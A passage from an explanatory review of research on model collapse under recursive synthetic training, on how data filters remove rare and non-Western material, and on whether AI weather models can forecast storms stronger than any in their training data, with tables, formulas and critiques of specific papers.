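Medical records allow a more direct test, because researchers can count mentions of particular conditions. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He and colleagues ran four generations of synthetic training on clinical text, X-ray reports and X-ray images. Each new language model started from the same base model and trained only on its predecessor's output, so the damage came from the data and not from tuning one model repeatedly.

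The table gives their results for GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on 790 hospital notes.

| Generation | Distinct tokens | Distinct medical terms | Perplexity on real notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 18,970 | 656 | 17 |
| 1 | 18,258 | 464 | 81 |
| 2 | 10,988 | 379 | 214 |
| 3 | 7,494 | 303 | 440 |
| 4 | 5,850 | 222 | 787 |

Specialised words disappeared first. In the first generation, the number of distinct medical terms fell by 29%, while the number of distinct tokens fell by only 4%.

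With a much larger set of 216,307 radiology reports, the vocabulary shrank from 12,078 words to about 200. By the fourth generation, no report in the sample mentioned a mass, a nodule or a fracture, though common diagnoses such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart still appeared.

The sampling settings probably explain part of this. He et al. generated the radiology reports at a temperature of 0.7, with only the 50 most likely tokens allowed and a top-p of 0.95. Even if every model copied its training data perfectly, four rounds at a temperature of 0.7 would have the same effect as one round at 0.24, because 0.7⁴ is 0.24. At that temperature, a choice between options with probabilities of 90% and 10% becomes a choice between 99.99% and 0.01%. The experiment is realistic in using settings that developers use, but it exaggerates the effect of repetition alone.

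Word counts can be misleading, as the eye-clinic notes show. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, was trained on 1,000 records of glaucoma patients, and its vocabulary grew from 11,195 distinct words to 37,456 over the generations. But most of the new words were irrelevant to eye care, and terms that distinguish the subtypes of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent. A setting that discouraged the model from repeating words may have contributed to the growth in vocabulary.

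For the X-ray reports, He and colleagues used a model that writes reports from chest X-rays. Each generation of the model was trained on the same 9,781 real images, paired with reports written by the previous generation. The share of reports that were unique fell from 96.2% to 0.9%. False reassurance, meaning a report of no acute findings when the X-ray showed a serious abnormality, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The real images couldn't prevent this because the reports used as correct answers no longer described them.

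Several of the paper's other figures for these reports conflict:

| Measure | One passage or chart | Another passage or chart |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | Detection fell from 82% to 30% | Detection rose from 34.2% to 95.2% |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | Detection fell from 83% to near zero | Detection rate remained stable |
| Reports calling the X-ray normal, at the start | 60% | 40.1% |
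| Fall in the composite safety score | 55% | 70% |

The abstract adds that pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and effusions vanished from the generated content. Some of the conflict may arise because detection among patients who have a condition differs from the share of all reports that mention it. But the paper also gives 95.2% as the final share of normal reports. If both 95.2% figures were right, at least 90% of reports would include a diagnosis of pneumothorax and also describe the X-ray as normal. More likely, one of the counts treated "no pneumothorax" as a finding of pneumothorax.

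The 60% may be the initial share of abnormal reports, since 40.1% normal leaves 59.9% abnormal. In the paper, the safety score falls from 0.843 to 0.381, a drop of 55%, so the 70% looks like a mistake.

The false reassurance figures are the same wherever they appear. They are probably shares of all reports. If 95% of final reports called the X-ray normal and the model detected only 8% of serious findings, the rate among patients with such a finding must have been far above 40%.

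The image experiment began with 5,534 real X-rays. By the fourth generation, consolidation and pneumonia appeared much less often, while more common conditions held roughly steady. The share of images that seemed to show men rose from 53% to 70%. However, another model labelled the images, and it may have misread them as their quality worsened.

Two physicians also corrected 100 discharge summaries without knowing which generation of model had written each one. They changed 57% of the text from the model trained on real summaries and about 88% of the text from the last two generations.

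Mixing in real data helped, but how much depended on the measure. A study by He and colleagues tested different proportions in training sets of 5,000 radiology reports. With no real reports, perplexity on real text rose 39-fold to 212 by the fourth generation. It reached only 8.2 with 25% real reports, 6.8 with 50% and 6.2 with 75%. Yet with 25% real reports, the model's own output contained just 43 distinct words, compared with 62 with no real reports. Choosing the most unusual real reports and the most realistic synthetic ones raised the count to 93, still far below the thousands at the start.

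The paper also concludes that adding more synthetic data worsened the results, because perplexity rose to 347 when the synthetic dataset grew each round, compared with 212 when its size was fixed. That conclusion is weak, since the 212 figure has a stated spread of plus or minus 209 and the two results may differ by chance.

### Keeping the earlier data

Older text generally stays on the web after a model is trained, so accumulation is closer to what happens there than replacement. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared the two schemes by training small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories. The loss on test stories rose with each generation when synthetic stories replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when they accumulated alongside the originals.

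Accumulation also gives later models more data, so the researchers ran a control in which each generation trained on a purely synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated one. Performance still got worse, though more slowly. In a diffusion model that generates the shapes of molecules, loss also rose under replacement and stayed roughly constant under accumulation.

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, worked out what accumulation does to the refitted bell curve. If each round adds n values, the expected variance tends to

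σ₀² × sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

This is above zero for any n greater than 1, and it is close to the original variance unless n is very small:

| Values added per round | Share of the original variance left in the long run |
|---|---|
| 10 | 84.3% |
| 100 | 98.4% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% |

Suppose each round's generated data replaces the previous data, and the generator calculates variance by dividing by the number of values, n. The fitted mean shifts with the random error of each sample, which removes a fraction 1/n of the expected variance. After k rounds, the expected variance is the original variance multiplied by (1 − 1/n)^k, which tends to zero as k grows.

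Under accumulation, batch number t makes up only 1/t of the pool, so its random error moves the pooled mean only 1/t as far. The squared error is then 1/t² as large, and the expected variance loses a fraction 1/(nt²). The product becomes

(1 − 1/n)(1 − 1/(4n))(1 − 1/(9n))… = sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

by a formula of Euler's. Later rounds do less and less damage, and the total damage is finite.

Fast enough growth in the dataset can also prevent collapse when old data are discarded. If the replacement dataset in round t has nₜ values, the factor for that round is 1 − 1/nₜ. The product of these factors still tends to zero if nₜ grows in proportion to t, but not if it grows in proportion to t². Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, proved that in simple models collapse happens with probability 1 unless the dataset grows fast enough or old data stay in use.

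Kazdan and colleagues found the same contrast when they fine-tuned Gemma 2, a family of Google language models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 examples of instructions and answers. Test loss rose under replacement and stayed bounded under accumulation. They also found that a small amount of synthetic data lowered test loss when real data were scarce but raised it when real data were plentiful.

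Accumulating data doesn't prevent collapse for every kind of model. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, constructed a family of distributions for which the first fit is almost perfect. After as many synthetic examples are added as there are real ones, the second fit has a substantial chance of collapsing, because it puts a tall, narrow spike of probability around generated data. The family is artificial, but the construction proves that accumulation prevents collapse only when the model meets certain conditions.

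### Eight meanings of "model collapse"

Researchers disagree about how serious model collapse is partly because they use the term for different things. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, went through 28 papers and found eight definitions:

| What gets worse | Definitions of collapse |
|---|---|
| Average loss on real data | It rises catastrophically; it rises at all; it grows without limit |
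| Shape of the distribution | Variance shrinks towards zero; whole clusters of cases vanish or merge; rare real cases vanish; unreal cases appear |
| Value of additional data | Loss falls with more data at a different rate than it would with real data |

Whether a result counts as collapse can depend on the definition. In an experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, the FID of generated faces doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the score had got worse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the levelling off as evidence that collapse had been avoided.

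Schaeffer and colleagues also found shifting definitions in the work of Shumailov and colleagues, who define early collapse as losing information about the tails, and late collapse as ending up with a distribution that hardly resembles the original. Their theorem about the bell curve proves two things: the variance tends to zero, and the expected squared distance from the original distribution grows without limit. The growing distance has nothing to do with the tails. It comes from the fitted mean, which takes a random step each round, so that

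E[(μₜ − μ₀)²] = tσ₀²/n

In a typical run, the steps shrink along with the variance, and the mean soon settles. Even this average is misleading about such runs, because rare runs in which the variance became very large keep it growing.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that rare real cases hadn't disappeared for OPT-125m, because the average perplexity levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model. They accept only that unreal passages had appeared. The levelling-off is evidence against unlimited deterioration in performance, but it is poor evidence about rare cases, because an average can level off after the tail has gone. The build-up of low-perplexity passages also suggests that the output did narrow.

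Researchers still disagree over terms. In *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, Xie and Hu (2026) define collapse as performance that degrades as more synthetic data enters training. They call it inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and generally irreversible. Their claim fits the results for replacement without contradicting those for accumulation, which start from different conditions.

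### Do rare cases survive when data accumulate?

Schaeffer and colleagues make a strong case that total collapse is not a practical threat. They point out that training datasets are growing, that their quality is improving, and that synthetic data join the real data instead of replacing them. Even under replacement, they argue, total collapse would take a very long time. In the resampling example, they put the expected number of rounds in proportion to the dataset's size multiplied by its entropy, a measure of variety. For web-sized data, that would allow developers to train trillions of models first. (The formula gives too long a time when there are very many kinds of item, since on average all copies descend from a single original within about two rounds per example in the dataset. For web-sized data that is still an enormous number.)

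Total collapse takes longer in a larger dataset, but the rarest items disappear just as quickly. An item with one expected copy has an 84% chance of disappearing within nine rounds of replacement, whether the dataset has a million examples or a quadrillion.

Schaeffer and colleagues forecast that models will lose some rare real cases, but say that "how many and how quickly is unclear". They add that, to their knowledge, nobody had connected definitions of model collapse other than average loss to the way data build up over time.

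Keeping the real data and adding generated data to it each round should, in principle, protect many rare items. If a generator copies frequencies perfectly, an item that appeared once in the real data always remains in the pool, and its share stabilizes as the pool grows. But such a generator never produces an item that was missing from the real data.

Only new real data can close the gap between a model and reality, and it has to arrive quickly enough. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) studies models that learn the pooled distribution perfectly, so adding a model's own output to the pool changes nothing. Adding real data in round t closes a fraction rₜ of the gap, where rₜ is the new real data's share of the enlarged pool. The gap closes completely only if the sum r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … is infinite.

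If every round adds equal amounts of real and synthetic data, rₜ is about 1/(2t). The sum of rₜ over all rounds is infinite, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. If each round adds nine synthetic examples for every real one, rₜ is about 1/(10t), and halving the gap takes about 1,000 times as many rounds. If the amount of synthetic data doubles every round while the amount of new real data stays constant, the sum is finite and part of the gap never closes.

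Those calculations assume that nobody can tell real data from synthetic. *Model non-collapse* (2025) calculates how much this increases the error when estimating how often each item occurs. If the number of new real examples in round t grows in proportion to t, while their share of the batch falls as 1/√t, the best possible squared error falls as t^(−1.5). It would fall as t^(−2) if the real examples were identified. After 100 rounds, the error is roughly ten times larger without that information.

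Real generators also produce less of the tail than they were trained on. Suppose a rare group makes up 0.1% of a million real examples, and no generator produces it. After nine rounds that each add a million synthetic examples, the group's share has fallen to 0.01%. All 1,000 real examples are still in the pool, so a model trained on the whole pool can learn from them, although each carries a tenth of its former weight. A model trained on a random million examples from the pool would get only about 100 of them.

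Kazdan and colleagues tested this kind of subsampling, in which the pool grows but each model trains on a fixed number of examples. In all five of their settings, test loss ended up higher than under full accumulation but lower than under replacement, and it usually levelled off. They didn't score rare cases separately. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows that selecting examples with a biased rule can do more harm than selecting them at random.

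In the most relevant experiment on rare details, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a series of variational autoencoders on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. When generated images replaced the earlier data, the generated faces ended up nearly identical. When generated images were added to the earlier data, the test loss rose much more slowly and the faces still varied in major ways such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to have disappeared. This might not count as collapse if collapse means that loss grows without limit, but it looks very much like tail loss.

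That is one type of model, and the researchers judged the missing details from sample images. They also mention a study by Martínez and colleagues in which a different image generator deteriorated quickly on a much smaller dataset, even with accumulation. The language results are more encouraging on average loss, but TinyStories is a poor test of rare knowledge because other language models wrote its stories at a kindergarten level.

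### When the generated data are labels

Recursive training can also damage models that only make predictions. A laboratory might measure thousands of genes in each sample but use an existing model to predict the outcome, because measuring it is expensive. Before fitting a new model, analysts often keep only the genes that score highest for association with the outcome.

In *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, Zhang and Chen (2026) studied what happens when each generation's outcomes come from a model trained on the previous generation's outcomes. The screening step gradually drops genes that it would have kept with real outcomes. They call this screening collapse. A later model can't undo it, even with real outcomes, because it no longer has access to the dropped genes.

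In their mathematical version, the true outcome is a weighted sum of a few relevant variables plus noise. There are p variables, and each generation's labelling model trains on r examples, where r is less than p. So few examples reveal only part of the weights. If the variables are independent, then after g generations

average weights = (r/p)^g × true weights

With half as many examples as variables, only about 6% of the signal remains after four generations. The scores of irrelevant variables still fluctuate by chance, so eventually the scores can't be used to tell which variables are relevant.

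If the labelling models add no noise of their own, screening ends up no better than picking variables at random. The chance that D randomly chosen variables include all s relevant ones is

D(D − 1)…(D − s + 1) / [p(p − 1)…(p − s + 1)]

If 3 of 4,088 variables are relevant and 100 are kept at random, the chance of keeping all 3 is about 1 in 70,000. Correlations between variables can also give an irrelevant variable a higher true score than a relevant one, in which case screening more examples only makes the wrong ranking more certain.

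Zhang and Chen tested the idea on a dataset with 71 observations and 4,088 gene measurements, using three screening methods and 100 random splits into training and test data. Over the generations, the generated outcomes agreed less with the real ones, and the selected genes drifted away from those selected using real outcomes. Models that used the drifted selection made larger errors even when refitted on real outcomes, so the choice of genes alone caused part of the damage.

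Using real outcomes for half the observations reduced the damage with all three methods. Accumulation preserved the selection best for the two methods based on correlation. The third method, based on mutual information, was less stable, but accumulation still greatly lowered the error of models trained on the generated outcomes.

In the theory's simplest case, with independent variables and no noise in the labels, a model trained on accumulated data never gains more information about the true weights than the first real batch provided. Each further round makes the estimate of that incomplete signal more precise, but if the first batch ranked a relevant variable too low, the ranking stays wrong.

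Screening collapse removes variables rather than rare cases, but it could particularly affect rare groups. A gene that influences the outcome in only 1% of patients has about a hundredth of the overall association it would have if it influenced the outcome in everyone, so its score would be among the first to become indistinguishable from noise. Zhang and Chen didn't test such a gene.

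## What do filters take out along with the bad data?

Filters often remove unusual but valid material. Many score an item by how closely it resembles common or well-regarded examples, so text in a dialect, a technical report or a photograph of a poor household can get a low score.

If a group makes up a share s of the data, and a filter keeps a fraction k of the group and a fraction m of everything else, then

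new share = s × k / (s × k + (1 − s) × m)

Suppose a dialect makes up 1% of a text collection, and a filter keeps 20% of the dialect text and 60% of the standard text. The dialect's share falls to 0.002/(0.002 + 0.594), or about 0.34%. In a collection of a million documents, the number in the dialect falls from 10,000 to 2,000. A second, independent filter with the same keep rates would reduce the share to about 0.11%.

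Developers accept such losses because most of what they remove is worthless. Suppose a million web pages include 300,000 pages of junk and 10,000 valid pages about rare subjects. A filter removes 80% of the junk, 5% of the ordinary pages and 60% of the rare ones. Junk falls from 30% of the collection to 8%. Someone who checked 100 of the removed pages would find about 86 pages of junk and two valid rare ones, so they would probably approve of the filter even though it discarded most of the rare pages. To notice the loss, a developer has to measure what share of each group the filter keeps.

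### Quality classifiers and perplexity cut-offs

A quality classifier learns to distinguish a reference collection, such as Wikipedia and published books, from random web pages. It then scores every new page by its resemblance to the reference, and the developer drops pages with low scores.

A perplexity cut-off uses a language model trained on reference text and drops pages that are too improbable under that model. If every token in a 100-token passage has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. If ten of those tokens are names or dialect words with a probability of 1/2,000, it rises to about 32. A cut-off at 30 would remove the passage, even though 90 of its tokens are ordinary.

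In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the quality classifier that OpenAI described for GPT-3. Its reference collection was Wikipedia, books, and web pages that Reddit users recommended. They applied the classifier to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers, then compared each school's average score with data about its area.

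Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. With other factors held constant, a school in an entirely rural county scored about 7 percentage points lower than one in an entirely urban county. Scores were only 1 point higher where local home values were twice as high. All the factors together explained 14% of the variation between schools, so a school's location was a weak guide to its score.

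Subject matter had a larger effect. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than pieces about food. The scores also had little to do with other ideas of quality. Articles from unreliable news sites scored about the same as those from reliable ones, and prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

Gururangan and colleagues scored text but didn't train language models on it, so their study can't show what a model would lose. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same collections, then fine-tuned and tested them on question-answering tasks from several fields. The table gives the results for C4, a large collection of English web pages. The toxicity filter removes pages that an automated scorer rates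 as insulting, obscene or threatening.

| Filter | Data kept | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 91% | +2.5% |
| Quality | 73% | +1.2% |
| Quality | 46% | +0.7% |
| Toxicity | 95% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity | 61% | −2.7% |

This is the best evidence here for quality filtering. A model trained after filtering had removed more than half the data did slightly better than one trained on all of it. The lightest filter raised scores on biomedical and academic questions by more than 6%, although the classifier tends to rate technical writing low. Every quality filter lowered scores on questions about books, by 2% to 7%. None of the categories isolates informal or rural writing, so filtering could still have hurt performance on the kind of text that Gururangan and colleagues studied.

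### Toxicity filters and deliberate removal

The toxicity filter lowered scores on questions unrelated to toxicity. Longpre and colleagues suggest this may be because there was less training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because the quality filter removed about as much data and raised scores.

Part of the explanation may be that highly toxic documents had higher quality scores than less toxic ones in both collections that Longpre and colleagues studied. Books had more profanity and sexual content than other sources, but also better prose. Removing the least toxic 8% of C4 instead raised the average score by 1.7%.

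Toxicity filtering made the models produce less toxic text, but it also made them worse at recognising toxic text, which matters if a developer wants to use them to moderate a forum. The models trained without the least toxic pages were the best at recognising toxicity on every test.

Gururangan and colleagues cite research by Dodge and colleagues in which word blocklists removed a disproportionate amount of text by and about minority groups.

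In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) shifted the argument to what happens after a developer tries to make the model less toxic. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4, plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive content. They varied the posts' share of the data from 0% to 25% and trained two models for each mixture.

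They expected a model that had seen few toxic examples to represent toxicity poorly. A network stores concepts as directions in its internal activity, and when it has more concepts than dimensions, some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues measure a concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

entanglement of concept i = largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

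Each v is a direction of length 1, so the result is 0 if the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if the concept shares a direction with another. In a tiny network with four dimensions and 12 patterns to learn, patterns that were scarce in the training data were more entangled, and adding examples of them made them less so. If toxicity shares a direction with a harmless concept, suppressing toxicity damages the harmless concept too.

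To suppress toxicity in the larger models, they tried steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from the toxic direction while it writes, as well as an instruction to be respectful and preference tuning. The table compares models trained on clean data with models trained on 10% 4chan posts. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and a higher loss on ordinary web text means a worse language model.

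| Treatment | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Preference tuning | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan posts was more toxic than the clean-data model, but it was less toxic after every treatment. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean-data model with strong steering, and its general ability suffered less. The lowest toxicity score, 2.6, is less impressive because the loss rose so much. When 4chan posts made up more than 10% of the training data, toxicity after steering rose again.

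The models were small, and the ones with 4chan posts had more data in total, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra variety. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning also gained very little, with toxicity of 37.6 instead of 39.3. Still, the result is a good reason to judge a toxicity filter by what the model writes after tuning as well as before.

Models trained on data filtered for toxicity were worse at detecting toxic text, and simple classifiers trained on their internal activity were about one percentage point less accurate on average. Filtered and unfiltered models were also tested with 200 adversarial prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Without steering, the attacks succeeded at least 80% of the time on both models. With strong steering, they succeeded 46% of the time on the filtered-data model and 38.5% on the other, though that difference could be due to chance.

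The argument for keeping toxic text doesn't apply as easily to hazardous knowledge, such as instructions for making a weapon. A model has to recognise an insult to avoid writing one, but most users never need it to know how to make a nerve agent. Li and colleagues themselves cite evidence that tuning doesn't remove a model's ability to write toxic text, and that later fine-tuning can accidentally make it write such text again. If the same is true of hazardous knowledge, removing it before training is safer than suppressing it afterwards.

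What the model loses depends on how much harmless material the filter removes along with the hazardous material. Suppose a collection of a million documents contains 100 hazardous ones, and a filter removes 95 of them along with 1% of the rest, or about 10,000 harmless documents. These would mostly come from related subjects, so if the collection contained only 20,000 harmless documents on virology, the model could lose up to half of them.

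### Image filters and the rest of the world

Developers of models that match images with text often filter their data by similarity. An existing model, usually CLIP, turns the image and its caption into two lists of numbers, x and y. The filter computes

cosine similarity = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

and keeps the pair if the result exceeds a threshold. *DataComp*, a comparison of filtering methods, also tested a filter that keeps images resembling the classes in ImageNet. *DataComp* (2023) reports that combining the two worked well on most tasks.

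A similarity filter has the same weaknesses as the model it uses. If CLIP has seen few Telugu captions, it can't tell whether one fits its photograph. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) reports that translating captions into English improved the trained models, but only when the whole pool was filtered again after translation. Many useful images had evidently failed the first filter because of their captions' language.

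Some developers drop every image without an English caption. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) measured the effect by training three models on each version of the data, each on 10 billion image–text pairs.

| Test | English captions only | All languages | All languages, translated to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| Matching photographs to captions (COCO) | 59.3% | 55.8% | 54.0% |
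| Landmarks around the world | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Household items in 63 countries | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |

The English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto. It correctly identified household items in 62.4% of photographs from the richest homes and 29.9% from the poorest. Training on translated captions from all languages narrowed that gap from 32.5 to 27.4 percentage points. A developer who tested only on ImageNet and COCO would have preferred the English-only model.

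Most of the benefit on household items came from combining global images with translated captions, since using the original captions raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. Pouget and colleagues also found that a model trained on global data and then briefly on English data could match the English-only model on the standard tests and still do better on the global ones. Training the English-only model on global data afterwards didn't repair it.

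In that comparison, the filter changed both the languages and the places in the data. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, separated the two. They used CLIP to select 5 billion English pairs from a web collection and compared them with a random sample of the same size. Training on the CLIP selection gave better results on standard Western tests but worse results on tests of cultural diversity. Both datasets were in English, so caption language can't explain the difference. Training on a selection made by a different classifier, which they had trained on multilingual data, also gave worse results on cultural diversity than training on the random sample.

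In the same study, Wang and colleagues increased the number of distinct unfiltered pairs from 10 billion to 100 billion without increasing the amount of training. The largest model's error on ImageNet fell only slightly, from 25.6% to 24.9%. But a smaller model's accuracy in identifying where photographs of homes came from rose from 35.9% to 41.7%.

More data didn't correct the imbalance between languages. Seven under-represented languages together made up 0.8% of the collection, so the researchers raised each to 1% by repeating its examples. Results improved considerably in those languages and fell slightly in common ones. Maori began at 0.001%, or about a million pairs out of 100 billion, so reaching 1% would mean showing each pair about a thousand times.

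### Pruning by difficulty

Data pruning removes examples to reduce the compute needed for training. A developer first trains one or more models briefly and gives each example a difficulty score, such as the size of the model's error on it. The developer then keeps the hardest examples, the easiest, or some mixture.

Filtering examples by difficulty is risky for the tail, because a filter that keeps easy examples discards rare cases and one that keeps hard examples also retains mislabelled ones. Usynin and colleagues note that rare and mislabelled cases look alike during training. They add that difficulty scores are often described as a less compute-intensive substitute for measuring memorisation, but that none of them measures it directly.

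Light pruning sometimes does little harm to individual classes. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) compared an image classifier trained on all of ImageNet with classifiers trained on 80% of the images, selected using three different scores. Accuracy stayed similar across the 1,000 classes, dropping very slightly for those that were already the weakest.

*DRoP* (2024) reports a much worse outcome for a 2023 pruning method, which had better average accuracy than its rivals on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet but very poor accuracy on the worst class. The two findings are compatible, since the damage can depend on the method and on how much data it removes. ImageNet classes are also large compared with the rare groups in a long tail, so stable class accuracies don't rule out losses among rare cases within each class.

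*DRoP* addresses this by setting a quota for each class according to the model's error on it, then choosing examples within the class at random. Suppose a developer must cut two classes of 1,000 images each to 1,000 images in total, and the model's error is 10% on one and 40% on the other. Quotas proportional to error would keep 200 images of the easy class and 800 of the hard one. The method greatly reduced the differences in accuracy between classes, even compared with training on the full dataset. However, it needs class labels, so it can't protect a group that nobody has labelled.

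### Selecting synthetic data by a narrow standard

Developers also filter generated data, often to guard against model collapse. They generate more examples than they need and keep those closest to a reference set of real data. Qiao and colleagues studied what happens when that set is narrow, as when a hospital can compare synthetic scans only with its own patients' scans.

In their mathematical version, a generator fits a normal distribution to a pool of data and produces new candidates. A selection rule keeps the fraction closest to a target, such as the centre of the hospital's data. The kept candidates join the pool, from which nothing is removed, and the generator fits the pool again. Qiao and colleagues proved that if the process starts near enough to the target, the pool's mean moves to the target and its variance tends to zero. After t rounds, the variance is at most proportional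 to t^(−ψ), a power law in which the positive constant ψ depends on the selection rule.

A one-dimensional case shows where the power law comes from. Suppose the target is the true mean, each batch is large, and the rule keeps the middle half of the candidates. The middle half of a normal distribution has only 14% of its variance. In round t, the new batch makes up 1/(t + 1) of the pool, so the variance V changes as follows:

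Vₜ = Vₜ₋₁ × [t/(t + 1) + 0.14/(t + 1)] = Vₜ₋₁ × [1 − 0.86/(t + 1)]

The logarithm of the product of these factors is roughly −0.86 × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(t + 1)). That sum grows like the logarithm of t, so the variance falls roughly as t^(−0.86).

| Rounds | Share of the original variance left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57% |
| 10 | 14% |
| 100 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Selection removes the tail first. After ten rounds, the generator's chance of producing a value more than two original standard deviations from the mean falls from 1 in 22 to about 1 in 17 million. Without selection, accumulating data in batches of 100 would preserve about 98% of the variance indefinitely.

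The variance can't fall faster than in proportion to 1/t, because the real data still make up 1/(t + 1) of the pool. The rare real cases also remain in the pool, but this generator can't use them because it fits a single bell curve to all the data.

Simulations with other distributions had similar results. After 200 rounds of accumulation, the spread of the data was between 95% and 104% of its original value without selection, and between 1.5% and 14% with it. Larger batches didn't help. But in a mixture with unequal clusters, the smallest cluster survived. Its weight was 16–17% with selection and 21–28% without, so selection reduced the spread much more than it reduced the smallest cluster's weight. Qiao and colleagues describe one of their distributions, the Laplace, as heavy-tailed, but its tails are exponential, so it just misses the usual definition.

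Their image experiments used diffusion models and divided the real images among ten parties, each with a skewed share. In every round the model generated 200,000 images, a selection rule added 50,000 of them to a growing pool, and the next model trained on 50,000 drawn from that pool. The first model trained on real images, but these never joined the pool and afterwards served only as references, so the conditions were harsher than those in the theorem. The table gives recall, the share of real images that the generated ones cover, after ten rounds. The last two rows show the researchers' proposed remedies.

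| Selection rule | CIFAR-10 (objects) | STL-10 (objects) | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Closest to the centre of the local data | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Matching how features vary together in the local data | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Shared average reference | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Separate reference for each party | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

These results support the theory less clearly than the simulations do. Selecting by a narrow reference reduced recall on CIFAR-10 but was far better than random selection on faces. Qiao and colleagues suggest that faces are so alike in structure that even a skewed reference preserves their basic features. The harm therefore depends on how much the local data differ from the whole.

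Another test of the idea used the language model Llama 2, with news articles and their summaries. The selection rule kept generated text that shared the most wording with technology articles. On other topics, models trained on this text did worse than models trained on a random selection. The gap appeared in the early rounds and persisted.

Both remedies let several institutions judge synthetic data together without exchanging their records. They use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. In one, the institutions repeatedly exchange intermediate datasets to build an artificial average of their data, and the selection rule keeps synthetic examples that bring the generated set closer to that average. In the other, each institution scores every example against its own artificial reference, and the rule favours a set that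 serves all the institutions. Separate references gave better results when the institutions' data differed greatly, but the institutions have to rebuild them whenever the synthetic candidates change.

The average reference can still reproduce a bias that most of the institutions share. Neither version can protect cases of a disease from being filtered out if none of the institutions has recorded it.

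## Can a forecasting model predict an extreme it was never shown?

When researchers removed every strong tropical storm from an AI weather model's training data, the model could no longer predict such storms. AI models have done much better with events that were unprecedented in one place but closely resembled events elsewhere in the training data.

Weather is a good subject for this question because the same physical laws govern weak storms and strong ones. Physics-based models calculate the weather from those laws, so the same equations apply when a storm exceeds the historical record. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. If they learned the underlying physics from weak storms, they might be able to predict stronger ones.

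### Removing the strongest storms

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this with FourCastNet, which predicts the weather six hours ahead and then uses its own forecast as the input for the next six hours. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data don't contain one. The training data covered 1979–2015 and came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

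They measured a storm's strength by the lowest air pressure at its centre, in hectopascals (hPa). Lower pressure means a stronger storm. They made five versions of the training data:

| Version | What the researchers removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong storms | All times when pressure fell below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, about a quarter of the data |
| Random control | The same amount of data, chosen at random from times without strong storms |
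| No western Pacific storms | All times when pressure fell below 988 hPa in the tropical western Pacific |
| No North Atlantic storms | All times when pressure fell below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |

The 988 hPa threshold roughly separates storms of Category 3 and above from weaker ones. Sun and colleagues trained five models on each version, 25 in all, and training each model took about a week on four graphics processors. They tested the models on 20 tropical cyclones from 2018–2023 whose pressure stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, roughly equivalent to Category 5. For each storm, every model made 51 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions.

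The usual accuracy scores did not show that anything was missing from the models trained without strong storms. These models were about as accurate as the full models and the random controls on ordinary weather, on Category 1 and 2 storms, and on the paths of the Category 5 storms.

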